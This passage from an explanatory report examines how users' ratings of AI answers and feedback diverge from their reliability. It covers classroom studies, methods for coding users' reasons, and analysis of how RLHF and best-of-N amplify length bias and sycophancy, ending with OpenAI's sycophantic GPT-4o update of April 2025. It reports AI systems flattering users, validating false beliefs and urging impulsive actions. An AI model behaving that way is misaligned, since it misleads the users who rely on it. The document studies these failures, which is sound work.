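The students' reasons suggest that an independent check would have been worthwhile. Some beginners chose comments because they looked detailed, and Liu and colleagues think beginners treat detail as a sign of usefulness. Other students found the small model wordy and generic. One noticed that, for work on generative AI, it had recommended sources from the early 2010s, a period with almost nothing relevant to cite. A student who knew less about the subject might have gone looking for those sources.

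Removing the names did not fully hide who wrote the comments. When asked afterwards, students correctly identified the human comments 71 per cent of the time in the introductory course and 81 per cent in operating systems. All seven students in the writing course recognised their instructor's comments, so they may have favoured a teacher they knew. In the two larger courses, most students preferred a machine's comments even though they could usually identify the human ones. But they were comparing the machine's comments with brief summaries by markers who were short of time.

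In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), Rüdian and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive comments from a teacher or from a Llama model that had been given ten earlier submissions with the teacher's comments to imitate. Students who did not know the source rated the two about equally helpful. Of the 22 who guessed the source, 13 were right, which is close to chance.

### Praise and usefulness in a physiotherapy course

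*Evaluation of Few-Shot AI-Generated Feedback on Case Reports in Physical Therapy Education* (Sudo, Noborimoto and Takahashi, 2025) compared two sets of comments that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on students' reports. For one set, the model was given nine of a teacher's comments on other students' reports as examples. For the other, it was given none. Thirty-five Japanese physiotherapy students compared the sets without knowing which was which, and 26 found the example-guided comments more useful overall. If students had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about six times in 1,000.

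The detailed ratings were less conclusive. Total scores on an 18-item questionnaire did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). Five items, including the three on fairness and one on usefulness, favoured the example-guided comments, while two favoured the other version, which made students feel more successful and less angry.

With 18 tests, about one is likely to look significant by chance. Sudo and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The smallest, 0.008 for anger, became about 0.14, so none of the 18 differences remained significant. The study also had fewer than half of the 74 participants the researchers had calculated they needed, so it could easily have missed real differences.

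The interviews help explain the overall preference, although only nine students took part. Six liked the praise in the version without examples, but two called it excessive and three said it lacked criticism. Students can apparently enjoy praise and still find another set of comments more useful, so an evaluator should ask separately about enjoyment and usefulness. Nobody checked whether either set was clinically correct. The examples may have made the comments more specific or only made them sound like a teacher's, and one student thought a teacher had written them while pretending to be an AI.

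The physics students also valued criticism. Each ranked three AI comments on the same argument, and 1,160 gave usable reasons. They mostly preferred comments from structured prompts, particularly one with instructions to give the correct answer, the student's strengths and limitations, and ways to improve. One student complained that the other comments were "just glazing my answer", while the preferred one pointed out the mistake.

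Another student chose a comment because it was right, and noticed that the other two had wrongly described the slope as negative. The slope is positive because the energy rises towards zero as distance increases. Seeing several comments can help a user spot an error when the comments disagree, but not when they all make the same mistake.

### Students who doubt AI comments

Many students do not trust AI comments, which is evidence against the idea that people generally prefer them regardless of quality. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence-Generated Feedback for Pharmacy Students* (Patel, Abouelsaad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 148 students who had received comments from a GPT-4 tool on their reviews of a journal article. Depending on the section of the assignment, 34.5 to 54.2 per cent of students said the comments were factually correct, and 61.5 to 76.2 per cent said they were clear. Only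 four of 146 students preferred the AI comments to those from classmates or teaching staff.

The accuracy figures make the students seem more dismissive than they were, because students could also answer "partially". For each section, at most 28 per cent said the comments were incorrect. The tool also had an obvious fault. Its designers had intended it for essays longer than the assignment's two-page limit, and it always suggested improvements, so it could ask for more detail in a section that was already complete.

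Perceived accuracy is how accurate the recipient thinks the comments are, while measured accuracy comes from an expert's judgment or comparison with a reference. Patel and colleagues state that they did not assess the comments' objective accuracy. A student might call a comment wrong because it is wrong, or because it criticises a paragraph she was proud of. She might also accept a false comment because it is clearly written. In the survey, many students found comments clear without believing them, but they all knew the comments came from AI, so general distrust of AI could explain this result.

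*Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025) also asked physics students to rate usefulness and accuracy separately. It then compared the AI's scores for written arguments by students who had chosen the right multiple-choice answer with its scores for arguments by students who had chosen a wrong one. This comparison partly checks the scores without relying on students' opinions, but it does not test the comments.

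Students in other studies also doubted the content of AI comments. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reviews work in which students praised the comments' clarity and tone but found them incomplete or unhelpful, and preferred human ones. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), twelve students said AI comments on their mathematical proofs lacked depth or did not fit the course. Two thought the AI was better than a teaching assistant in some respects, such as identifying the exact line that was unclear.

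Knowing the source does not explain all of this. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which students who didn't know the source of each comment rejected more than 40 per cent of AI comments on their academic writing, compared with under 20 per cent of instructors' comments. The trainee therapists gave their peers' comments a median rating of 3 for being constructive and helpful and the AI's comments a 2, but only nine trainees answered that survey.

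Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, analysed 2,988 appraisals by 283 Estonian students, who used an AI tool of their choice with a standard prompt. The students found the comments helpful more often than not, and about a tenth found the AI unhelpful. Complaints became more common towards the end of the semester, so a survey after the first essay would have overestimated the tools' later popularity.

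These studies probably disagree largely because students compared the AI with different kinds of human feedback. A rushed summary from a marker is easier to beat than detailed comments from an instructor who knows the student. The results don't show that students generally prefer AI comments, or that they reject inaccurate ones. Finding out whether they reject inaccurate comments would require experts to check the accuracy of the comments students rated.

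Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, came closer to this by collecting ratings from both students and experts. In a machine learning course with 88 students, teaching assistants saw an AI draft of the comments for randomly chosen submissions, which they could use, edit or ignore. Students rated the comments written with and without drafts almost equally useful (a difference of −0.01, with a standard error of 0.06), while experts generally preferred the AI-assisted comments because they were more specific. Students did not prefer the worse comments, but their ratings did not reflect the advantage that experts saw. The experts judged overall quality, so the result does not show whether students would prefer less accurate comments.

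### Better drafts without better test scores

Lu and colleagues tested whether students' work improves when teaching assistants have AI help writing comments. In their randomised trial, 354 economics students wrote two essays and revised each after receiving comments. The teaching assistants saw an AI suggestion for each marking criterion on one of each student's essays and worked without AI on the other. A teaching assistant had to approve every AI comment before a student saw it.

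Average scores rose from 47 per cent on the first draft to 69 per cent on the final one with AI suggestions, and from 50 to 67 per cent without them. After adjustment for first-draft quality and other differences, the AI-assisted comments led to final drafts about 5 points better, a standardised effect of 0.50.

A language model whose labels closely matched those of two researchers judged that 97.6 per cent of the comments that reached students were accurate with AI, and 96.0 per cent without. The AI's own judgements were less reliable. Teaching assistants overturned 11.3 per cent of its decisions on whether an essay met a criterion. On first drafts, they overturned 4.7 decisions per essay in the first assignment and 0.7 in the second, which had simpler criteria. Without their review, the AI would have passed these apparent mistakes on to students.

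Revisions were better when teaching assistants used more of the AI's criticisms, while the amount of AI praise made no detectable difference. This is a correlation. Comments written with AI were also longer, averaging 286 words compared with 157 without it, so some of the benefit may have come from receiving more feedback.

The scoring may also have favoured the AI-assisted group. GPT-4o graded the drafts by the same method that had produced the suggestions, so students who followed the suggestions were improving what it would check. A human expert graded 60 of the essays, and GPT-4o's decisions matched the expert's 84.6 per cent of the time. This supports the scoring in general, but the improvement would be more convincing if it also appeared in human grades.

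After handing in each final draft, students could take a quiz for extra credit. The graders did not know which comments the students had received. The AI-assisted group averaged 59 per cent and the other group 56. However, more of the AI-assisted group's results came from the first quiz, which was much easier, and this imbalance accounts for about three points. In the adjusted analysis, the difference was −0.7 points and not significant (p = 0.31).

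This analysis held the quality of the final draft constant, so it could have hidden learning that came from writing a better essay. Any such effect was probably small, since a draft that scored 5 points higher was associated with a quiz score less than half a point higher. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gave students too little practice with each idea. A developer who looked only at the drafts would have seen a clear success, even though the quiz showed no sign that students had learned more.

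### Wanting feedback without a measured benefit

*FaciliTrain* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a voice system that teaches people to lead group discussions. Users practise five techniques with simulated participants, such as inviting someone to speak or connecting two people's views. In a pilot with 12 people, six received AI comments on each attempt and six reflected on their own. Everyone then led a new simulated discussion without comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for using the techniques averaged 0.63 in the group that had received AI comments and 0.64 in the group that had not.

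The researchers then showed participants the other version of the training. Almost all preferred AI feedback to practising alone, and one asked what practice would mean without feedback. Those who had received the AI feedback would not give it up, even when they criticised its accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues call the result inconclusive. With six people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference, and the AI group had more experience to begin with. The result therefore doesn't establish that people wanted comments that didn't help them. The choice was also between imperfect feedback and none, and someone could sensibly prefer comments that are sometimes wrong to no comments. To show a preference-reliability gap, the study would have had to offer a choice between more and less accurate comments.

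The AI group's self-rated comfort fell by 0.67 points during training, while the other group's rose by 0.33. The AI group started out much more comfortable, which may explain part of the change. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the comments made people notice their weaknesses. If so, a developer who measures success by comfort could penalise an assistant for useful criticism.

### Feeling that one has learned

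Zhao and colleagues measured perceived learning and performance on a test without AI. They recruited 91 adults online for a short lesson on instructional design. Participants answered practice questions and received either a person's comments, a relevant lecture slide, GPT-4o's comments, or GPT-4o's comments with the slide. Each group had 22 to 24 people. The first three columns of figures show the share who agreed with each statement, and the last shows the average gain from a test before the lesson to the same test afterwards.

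| Type of feedback | Suggestions were actionable | Trusted the feedback | Had learned enough | Test gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments | 68% | 82% | 82% | 9.5 |
| Slide | 52% | 65% | 87% | 12.5 |
| AI comments | 88% | 50% | 75% | 13.4 |
| AI comments and slide | 59% | 68% | 77% | 14.8 |

The AI comments were the most actionable but the least trusted, so these participants did not take practical advice as proof of reliability. People who received AI comments were also the least likely to say they had learned enough, although their average test gain was the second highest. People who received human comments felt more confident about their learning but gained the least.

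The differences in test gains were not significant, so the table does not show that AI comments taught people more. It does show that perceived learning would have been a poor substitute for the test, because the four groups ranked quite differently on the two measures. The gains also cannot show how much any of the feedback helped, because every group received feedback, and everyone had studied the lesson and already seen the test questions. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it did not measure how much people would remember a few weeks later.

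A stronger trial could randomly assign students to one of two assistants or to no comments, and have experts check the comments for invented and missed faults. Students would rate the comments before seeing their marks, then revise their work for blind grading. Some weeks later, they would do a new task alone. Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 350 students to detect a standardised effect of 0.3, so a pilot with a dozen people in each group would be far too small. After recording the students' first ratings, the researchers should correct any harmful advice before students rely on it.

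## Reading users' written comments against their ratings

The parent, the plumber and the tenant all voted for the long answer about lead, but a written sentence from each could show that they had different reasons. The parent might write that the answer was clear, the plumber that he wanted the checklist, and the tenant that the assistant had been kind.

More rating scales would be a poor substitute for written comments. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on political issues for approval, fairness, bias against their view and several other things. All the ratings tended to rise and fall together, probably because people answered each question largely from one general impression. That impression can influence a comment too, but the user decides what to mention.

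### Asking for the reason

The evaluator should ask users for their reason right after they choose, while both answers are still on the screen and before any question that names a quality such as accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' coursework study, students answered "What is the reason you chose this response over the others?" before they saw the rating scales. If the scales had come first, many students would probably have borrowed their wording.

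The question also has users compare the two answers. Stray and colleagues asked participants what they liked or disliked about a single answer, which suits a study where each person rates one answer at a time. A user who was asked this after choosing between two answers could truthfully say that the chosen one was clear, even if the other was just as clear.

After the user has written a reason, the evaluator can ask whether they checked any claims and, if so, how. This question has to come last because it implies that a careful person would have checked.

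### Coding the comments

To count what people write, coders assign each comment to one or more categories, called codes. A codebook defines each code and includes examples and a rule for borderline cases.

The codes should separate praise, complaints and requests, because the same word can appear in all three. "Concise" is praise in "nice and concise" but part of a request in "could be more concise". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) wrote rules for this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* to analyse comments in PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of AI answers. Their rules split a comment at full stops and at words such as "but", so "detailed, but too long" counts as praise for detail and a request for a shorter answer. The rules skip negated phrases such as "not too long", and remarks about the user's own prompt or a slow reply.

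A study of reliability needs three more codes, for comments that call the answer accurate, comments that mention checking a claim, and comments that point out a particular error. If one code covered both impressions, such as "Very informative", and checks, such as "I looked up the filter standard", the study couldn't distinguish users who trusted the answer from users who verified it.

Coders should read the comments in random order, without seeing the ratings or the reliability scores. A coder who knows that an answer is wrong may read "seems right to me" as carelessness, but read the same words about a correct answer as good judgement. Some comments, such as "the second point was great", make no sense without the answer. Coders can set these aside and read them later with the answer, but still without its score.

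At least two people should code the same sample independently, and the evaluator should report their agreement on each code, because an average over all codes could hide poor agreement on a rare one, such as mentions of checking. Liu and colleagues' two coders discussed their differences until they agreed, and did not calculate an agreement statistic. This is an accepted way to identify themes, but it doesn't show whether two other coders would get the same counts.

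### An example with a popular wrong answer

In an invented example, 200 parents see the short, correct answer about lead beside the long, wrong one. Each parent chooses one, writes a comment explaining why, and then rates it from 1 to 5. The 130 who choose the long answer give it an average of 4.6, while the 70 who choose the short one give it 4.1. Two people then code the comments without knowing which answer is right.

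| Content of the comment | Chose the long, wrong answer (130) | Chose the short, correct answer (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Praises clarity or layout | 91 (70%) | 28 (40%) |
| Praises the checklist or other detail | 52 (40%) | 0 |
| Calls the answer accurate or informative | 39 (30%) | 21 (30%) |
| Asks for a shorter answer | 13 (10%) | 0 |
| Mentions checking a claim | 0 | 14 (20%) |
| Complains about the boiling advice | 0 | 7 (10%) |

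The comments suggest that people who chose the wrong answer were mainly judging how it read. Most praised its clarity, and none mentioned checking it. Parents also called the wrong answer accurate or informative as often as the right one, so in this sample such praise doesn't indicate whether an answer is true. With only the ratings, the evaluator might have attributed the 4.6 to good advice.

None of the 130 comments mentions checking, so probably fewer than 3 per cent of such voters would mention it. But a parent could check a claim and not think it worth writing down, so the comments don't prove that nobody checked. They also don't prove that voters chose the long answer because it was clear. That answer also had a checklist and praise for the question, and people may call an answer clear because they already like it. Some of the 52 who praised the detail may have seen the error and not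 minded, as the plumber did.

All 14 parents who mentioned checking chose the correct answer, but this doesn't show that checking helped them, because they may have known more about lead to begin with.

An experiment could settle some of this. The evaluator could correct the boiling advice in the long answer, leave the rest alone, and show the pair to new parents. If about 65 per cent still chose the long answer, the error had made little difference to the vote. The evaluator could then restore the error, break up the tidy layout and see whether the share fell. The comments indicate which changes to try first.

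### Requests and ratings in PRISM

Chen and colleagues tested whether people's comments fit their ratings. They used data from 1,396 people living in 35 countries, who rated 29,347 answers from 21 models in late 2023. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important certain attributes of AI answers were to them. Of the seven attributes the researchers analyzed, helpfulness (89.6 on average) and being factual and informative (88.7) scored highest. Participants then held a median of six conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Participants also wrote a comment on each conversation. The median comment was 25 words long.

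Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt to estimate how much each of 12 features of the text counted in the ratings. Length counted most: an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals received 5.56 more points, after allowing for the model that wrote it and the other features. Lists and headings raised the rating by 1.93 points per standard deviation, and language about refusing or being an AI lowered it by 2.14. The opening survey had not asked about any of these features.

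Under the coding rules, 7 per cent of participants asked at least once in their comments for a shorter answer, and 24 per cent asked at least once for a longer or more detailed one. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would give length a weight of very roughly 2.5 points, compared with the average of 5.6. The link remained when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so people were not just defending ratings they had already given.

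Participants' relative priorities, such as whether they ranked creativity above safety, did not detectably predict the weight they gave to length. Their absolute importance ratings added some information, mainly because people who cared more about answers reflecting their values rewarded length less, which Chen and colleagues had not expected. A settings page that asks users to rank "accurate", "creative" and "safe" would therefore probably not reveal how long they like their answers to be. Chen and colleagues suggest asking about length directly.

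Oddly, a request for a shorter answer had no detectable link with the weight on length in the ratings from the same conversation. This may be because participants commented after the whole conversation, while the analysis used their ratings of the first answers. Some may also have picked a long answer as the best of the four and then complained about its length.

These answers were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words, and 12.9 per cent stopped mid-sentence because the researchers had capped their length. This may be why many more people asked for longer answers than for shorter ones. With assistants that write several hundred words, more people could easily ask for shorter answers than for longer ones.

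### Perceived qualities and measurable features

"Informative" describes a perceived quality, an impression that a reader forms of an answer. Readers often form this impression from measurable features such as length, so a user who never mentions length can still be influenced by it.

Chen and colleagues devised a text measure for each of the seven attributes. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, leaving out capitals at the start of sentences. This count had almost no association with how factual and informative participants thought their chosen answer was (0.01 in standardised units). Length had the strongest association of the 12 features, at 0.09 when they used the difference in length between the chosen answer and the alternatives, and 0.16 when they used the chosen answer's length alone. These associations are small, but they fit a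 simple explanation of some preference-reliability gaps, which is that people prefer long answers because they seem informative.

After each conversation, participants also scored how much each quality had influenced their choice. These scores were much more strongly associated with their impression of the quality (0.55, standardised) than with any measured difference between the texts (0.05 or less). A participant who writes "I chose it because it was informative" may therefore be honestly reporting an impression, but the comment doesn't show what created it. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring the text directly as well as asking for reasons.

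The distinction also affects whether people seem to act on their stated priorities. Chen and colleagues measured this with a coefficient that is zero if giving an attribute higher priority makes no difference to how strongly a person rewards it. With the text measures, the average was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. It rose to 0.93 when they replaced these measures with other participants' opinions of each model. When they deliberately matched priorities with the wrong attributes, it was −0.06.

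People who valued factual answers thus tended to reward models that others considered factual. A researcher with only the text measures would have wrongly concluded that stated priorities are unrelated to ratings. But part of the difference may be because the opinions were averaged over many people, which makes them less noisy than a measure of one text. Other participants may also have been wrong about which models were factual, especially if they too were impressed by longer answers.

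The study did not score factual accuracy. Its text measure counts wrong dates the same as right ones, and nobody independently checked the answers' claims. The results therefore show what people rewarded and how they described it, but not whether they preferred less reliable answers. Chen and colleagues call for independent annotation of factual correctness. With that annotation, their method could be used to look for a gap between preference and reliability.

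The comments also did little to help predict individual choices. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8 per cent of pairs correctly. Adding each person's requests and remarks on formatting from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.24, not corrected for the 12 comparisons in the analysis). Switching to a more flexible model with no personal information added 1.11 points.

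The gain was small partly because the rules extracted no usable information from most people's comments, and partly because individual tastes are hard to estimate from six conversations. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the feature weights separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. A developer with a similar amount of data would do better to improve the general model first and use the comments to understand what groups of users reward.

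### Having a model extract the reasons

Stray and colleagues had 29,736 comments, too many for a small team to read closely. Each participant had commented on four answers, writing at least 60 characters each time. The researchers called an answer liked if its average score was at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and disliked if its average was 0.25 or lower. Liked answers made up 37 per cent of cases and disliked answers 8 per cent.

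The researchers gave GPT-5 a random sample of 200 comments on liked answers and asked for 10 to 20 common reasons, each with a description. They ran this three times, did the same for disliked answers, and merged the lists by hand into 25 reasons for liking an answer and 22 for disliking one. A smaller model then marked which reasons appeared in each comment. They withheld the AI's answer from this model so that it would pick out only what the participant had noticed.

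The AI models wrote some answers without instructions to take a side or balance the two sides. When participants liked these answers, 82 per cent of comments praised clarity and conciseness and 75 per cent praised a respectful, neutral tone, but only 24 per cent mentioned factual accuracy and 10 per cent mentioned evidence. When participants disliked them, 49 per cent of comments complained of one-sidedness and 6 per cent of factual errors. This resembles the pattern in the lead example, but the questions were about contested political values, so participants may have had little reason to mention facts. The study also did not score the answers for accuracy.

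The exact percentages are also uncertain, because Stray and colleagues report no comparison between the model's coding and a person's. For liked answers of this kind, the percentages add up to almost five reasons per comment, which is a lot if many participants wrote little more than the 60-character minimum, about a dozen words. Some people surely wrote more, but the model may also have counted reasons that the comments didn't give.

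A model asked for common reasons can also leave out the ones that matter most for reliability. If a reason appears in 1 per cent of all comments, a random sample of 200 has about a 13 per cent chance of missing it. Even if the sample includes it, the model may leave it out because the instructions ask for common reasons. An evaluator who wants to know whether users check claims should add a code for that by hand before the counting starts.

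### Reasons for wanting help with an email

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, compared people's reasons with their choices more directly. They had GPT-5 write 16 work scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine, then reviewed each one. Fifty people who regularly handled work email each compared 15 pairs, chose which email they would rather have an AI draft for, and gave a reason. At the end, they ranked the four factors and described how they had decided.

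Effort predicted the choices best, with a rank correlation of 0.60 across the 16 emails, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong for a difference of 0.12. Participants erred more by ranking urgency so high at all than by placing it slightly above effort.

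Even that may partly result from averaging. Participants seemed keener on help with urgent routine emails than with urgent unfamiliar ones, though the interaction was not statistically significant. Urgency could have opposite effects on the two kinds of email that cancel out in the average.

Participants mentioned urgency in 20.3 per cent of the reasons they gave on the spot and in 66 per cent of their later reflections. Lai and colleagues see this as exaggeration in hindsight. But people named nearly three reasons each in the later answers and about one on the spot, and urgency's share of all reasons named rose only from about 20 to 23 per cent. The later question was also about emails in general, so the figures are weak evidence that memory distorted the reasons. The better reason to ask straight away is that users can still see what they are explaining.

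The coding scheme also affected which reason seemed most common. Urgency was the largest single code among the reasons participants gave on the spot. But 14.7 per cent of those reasons were that the email was complex to write, and 12.8 per cent were that it was too simple to need AI. Both concern effort, and together they outnumber the mentions of urgency. Grouped this way, participants' immediate reasons match their choices fairly well.

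Lai and colleagues also tried to predict the choices with simple rules. Weights based on the stated ranking predicted 57.7 per cent of choices correctly, equal weights 58.9 per cent, and weights based on observed choices 61.3 per cent. The last rule had an advantage because its weights apparently came from the same choices it was used to predict. The study shows that a developer who designs from a survey should also test the design against what users choose. It doesn't show that users misjudge accuracy, because it concerns when people want help and not which answer they prefer.

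### Limits of self-report and their remedies

People may invent plausible reasons for their ratings. Chen and colleagues summarise a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people have limited access to the causes of their judgements, so they explain them with a general theory of what ought to have mattered and are right only when that theory is right. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment in which people explained choices they had not made. People's stated values can conflict with their choices too. In the falsehood-marking experiments, most participants picked a false answer while commenting that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance. The remedy is to treat each reason as a hypothesis and test it by changing the feature users mention and seeing whether their choices change.

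Few users write comments unless asked, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 2 per cent of them write, while 10 per cent of the 100 dissatisfied users do. The developer receives 18 positive comments and 10 negative ones, so 36 per cent of the comments are negative although only 10 per cent of users are dissatisfied. The developer should ask a random sample of users for a comment, report how many replied, and compare the ratings of those who wrote with the ratings of those who did not. Compulsory comments, as in Stray and colleagues' study, cover everyone but can lead some users to write filler, so someone has to screen them for copied or irrelevant text. A few unsolicited remarks can still be a useful warning, as when testers told OpenAI that its GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

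Users also cannot report errors they missed, so an answer that drew no complaints may still contain errors. Experts should check answers that received only praise as well as those that drew complaints. The evaluator can also plant errors in some test answers and count how many comments mention them. If only five readers in 100 mention a planted error, the absence of complaints about other answers is weak evidence that they are correct. The evaluator should tell participants about the planted errors before they leave.

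Finally, automatic coding adds its own mistakes, whether it uses a language model or a set of rules. To measure them, a person should code a random sample of the comments that the program flagged for a code and another of those it did not. The flagged sample is enough to estimate precision, the share of flagged comments that the person also assigns to the code. Estimating recall, the share of all comments belonging to the code that the program found, also requires the unflagged sample, because it shows what the program missed.

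Chen and colleagues ran this check with an independent coder and 222 comments that they had not used to develop their rules. For requests for longer answers, precision was 0.75, but recall was only 0.18, because the rules missed indirect requests such as asking for more examples. The rules had flagged 295 of 7,518 conversations, or 3.9 per cent. An evaluator can estimate the true number like this:

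true number ≈ flagged × precision / recall = 295 × 0.75 / 0.18 ≈ 1,230

That is about 16 per cent of the conversations, four times the share that the rules found. The estimate is rough because the 95 per cent interval for recall ran from 0.11 to 0.38, which would put the share between about 8 and 27 per cent.

This correction works for totals but not for comparisons between answers, because the program may make more mistakes in one group of comments than in another. If most of the mentions of checking it missed were in long comments, and people who chose the wrong answer wrote longer comments, those people would seem to have checked less than they did. The human sample should therefore be large enough to estimate precision and recall separately for people who chose the right answer and people who chose the wrong one.

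## What happens when ratings steer training and release

In the invented sample used earlier, 64 per cent of users chose the wrong answer when it was the longer one. A company that reads those votes gets a misleading survey result. If it also trains its assistant on them, later users will get wrong answers more often.

### From votes to the next assistant

A reward model trained on these votes rewards length more than correctness. The fitted weights were 0.86 for being the longer answer and 0.29 for being the correct one, so the long, wrong answer about lead scores 0.57 higher than the short, correct one.

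Training can turn this moderate preference into a near-certainty. In best-of-N sampling, the easiest method to follow, a model drafts N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose the assistant writes the long, wrong answer in 30 per cent of its drafts and the short, correct one in the rest. The chance that at least one draft is long and wrong is 76 per cent with four drafts (1 − 0.7⁴) and 94 per cent with eight, and the reward model always picks such a draft when there is one. More than a third of users had voted for the correct answer, but their votes only narrowed the gap in scores, and best-of-N selects the higher score however small the gap.

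Reinforcement learning is more gradual, because of the penalty on moving away from the starting model. In the idealised version that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, each answer's new probability is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high scores. In the lead example, training multiplies the odds of the long, wrong answer by e^(0.57β). That answer's share rises from 30 per cent to 43 per cent when β is 1, and to 88 per cent when β is 5.

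In the next round of ratings, the change looks like an improvement. If users compare the assistant trained at β = 5 with the original, they prefer the new one 58 per cent of the time, counting each pair of identical answers as half a win. But its accuracy on this question has fallen from 70 to 12 per cent. Researchers reported in 2024 that training on human approval can raise evaluators' error rates, so the ratings may also become less informative with each round.

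### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Under light training pressure, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under heavy pressure, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can make agreement more common, even if the correcting answers have the higher average.

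The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed with users before training. If a model never says that boiling removes lead, training can't reinforce that answer, however highly the reward model would score it.

The difference in reward between an agreeing answer and a correcting one depends on the average log-odds of raters' votes, not on how many pairs the agreeing answer wins. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the last, so the average is −0.09. The reward therefore slightly favours correction, even though agreement won nine pairs. One error that almost everyone recognises can outweigh several that most people miss. This assumes unlimited votes and a reward model that can fit them exactly.

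Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion or an unfounded objection from the user. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

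These reward models favoured correction in most cases, but a model that had been through full reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than its counterpart without that training. A minority of prompts could produce this result if the model was rarely sycophantic on the rest to begin with, because training could then reduce sycophancy only slightly on those.

The mechanism extends beyond agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar logic to a bias caused by changes in the raters' own state.

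### Choosing between two systems

A company that uses ratings to decide which model to release can also end up choosing the less accurate one, even if it never trains on those ratings. Suppose system A is right 80 per cent of the time and system B 74 per cent, and B's answer is always longer. If their errors are independent and the two weights above also apply when the answers are equally correct, B wins about 70 per cent of comparisons.

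| Pair of answers | Share of comparisons | B's chance of winning | Contribution to B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | 64.4% | 70.3% | 45.3 points |
| Only B right | 14.8% | 76.0% | 11.2 points |
| Only A right | 20.8% | 63.9% | 13.3 points |
| Total | 100% | – | 69.8 points |

The result depends most on the assumption about equally correct answers. Pairs of such answers make up nearly two thirds of the comparisons, yet the weights came from pairs in which exactly one answer was right. If users had no preference between equally correct answers, B would win 57 per cent of all comparisons. It would lose overall only if it won fewer than about 40 per cent of the equally correct pairs. The assumption that errors are independent hardly matters, since B's win rate stays near 70 per cent whether the two systems fail on the same questions or on different ones.

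Greater accuracy would not help A much. Even if A were always right and B always wrong, B would win 64 per cent of comparisons, because length counts for more than correctness in the model. A team judged by this win rate would gain more by making A's answers longer than by making them more accurate. Real users would presumably notice a system that was always wrong, so the model should not be trusted at that extreme, but the team has the same incentive when choosing between small improvements.

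Users can also rate an assistant lower for reasons unrelated to the length of its answers. In Naveed and Fain's study, the persona that held to correct answers best under pressure had the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, so a company choosing by those ratings would have dropped it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a decision of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

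Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's own test sets, and users in a small live trial (an A/B test) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease, and released the model.

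The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because one of its measures, thumbs-up ratings, had also been one of the training signals. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings can be expected to earn more of them, whether or not its answers have improved.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The company changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

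OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, steer the model away from sycophancy in training, let more users test models before release, and give people more control over the assistant's personality. Long-term satisfaction may be a better signal than a quick thumbs-up, but it is still a preference signal, and a parent who never finds out about the lead could remain satisfied for years.

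OpenAI made a more useful promise in its second post, on 2 May. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, introduce an optional early testing phase, and give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.

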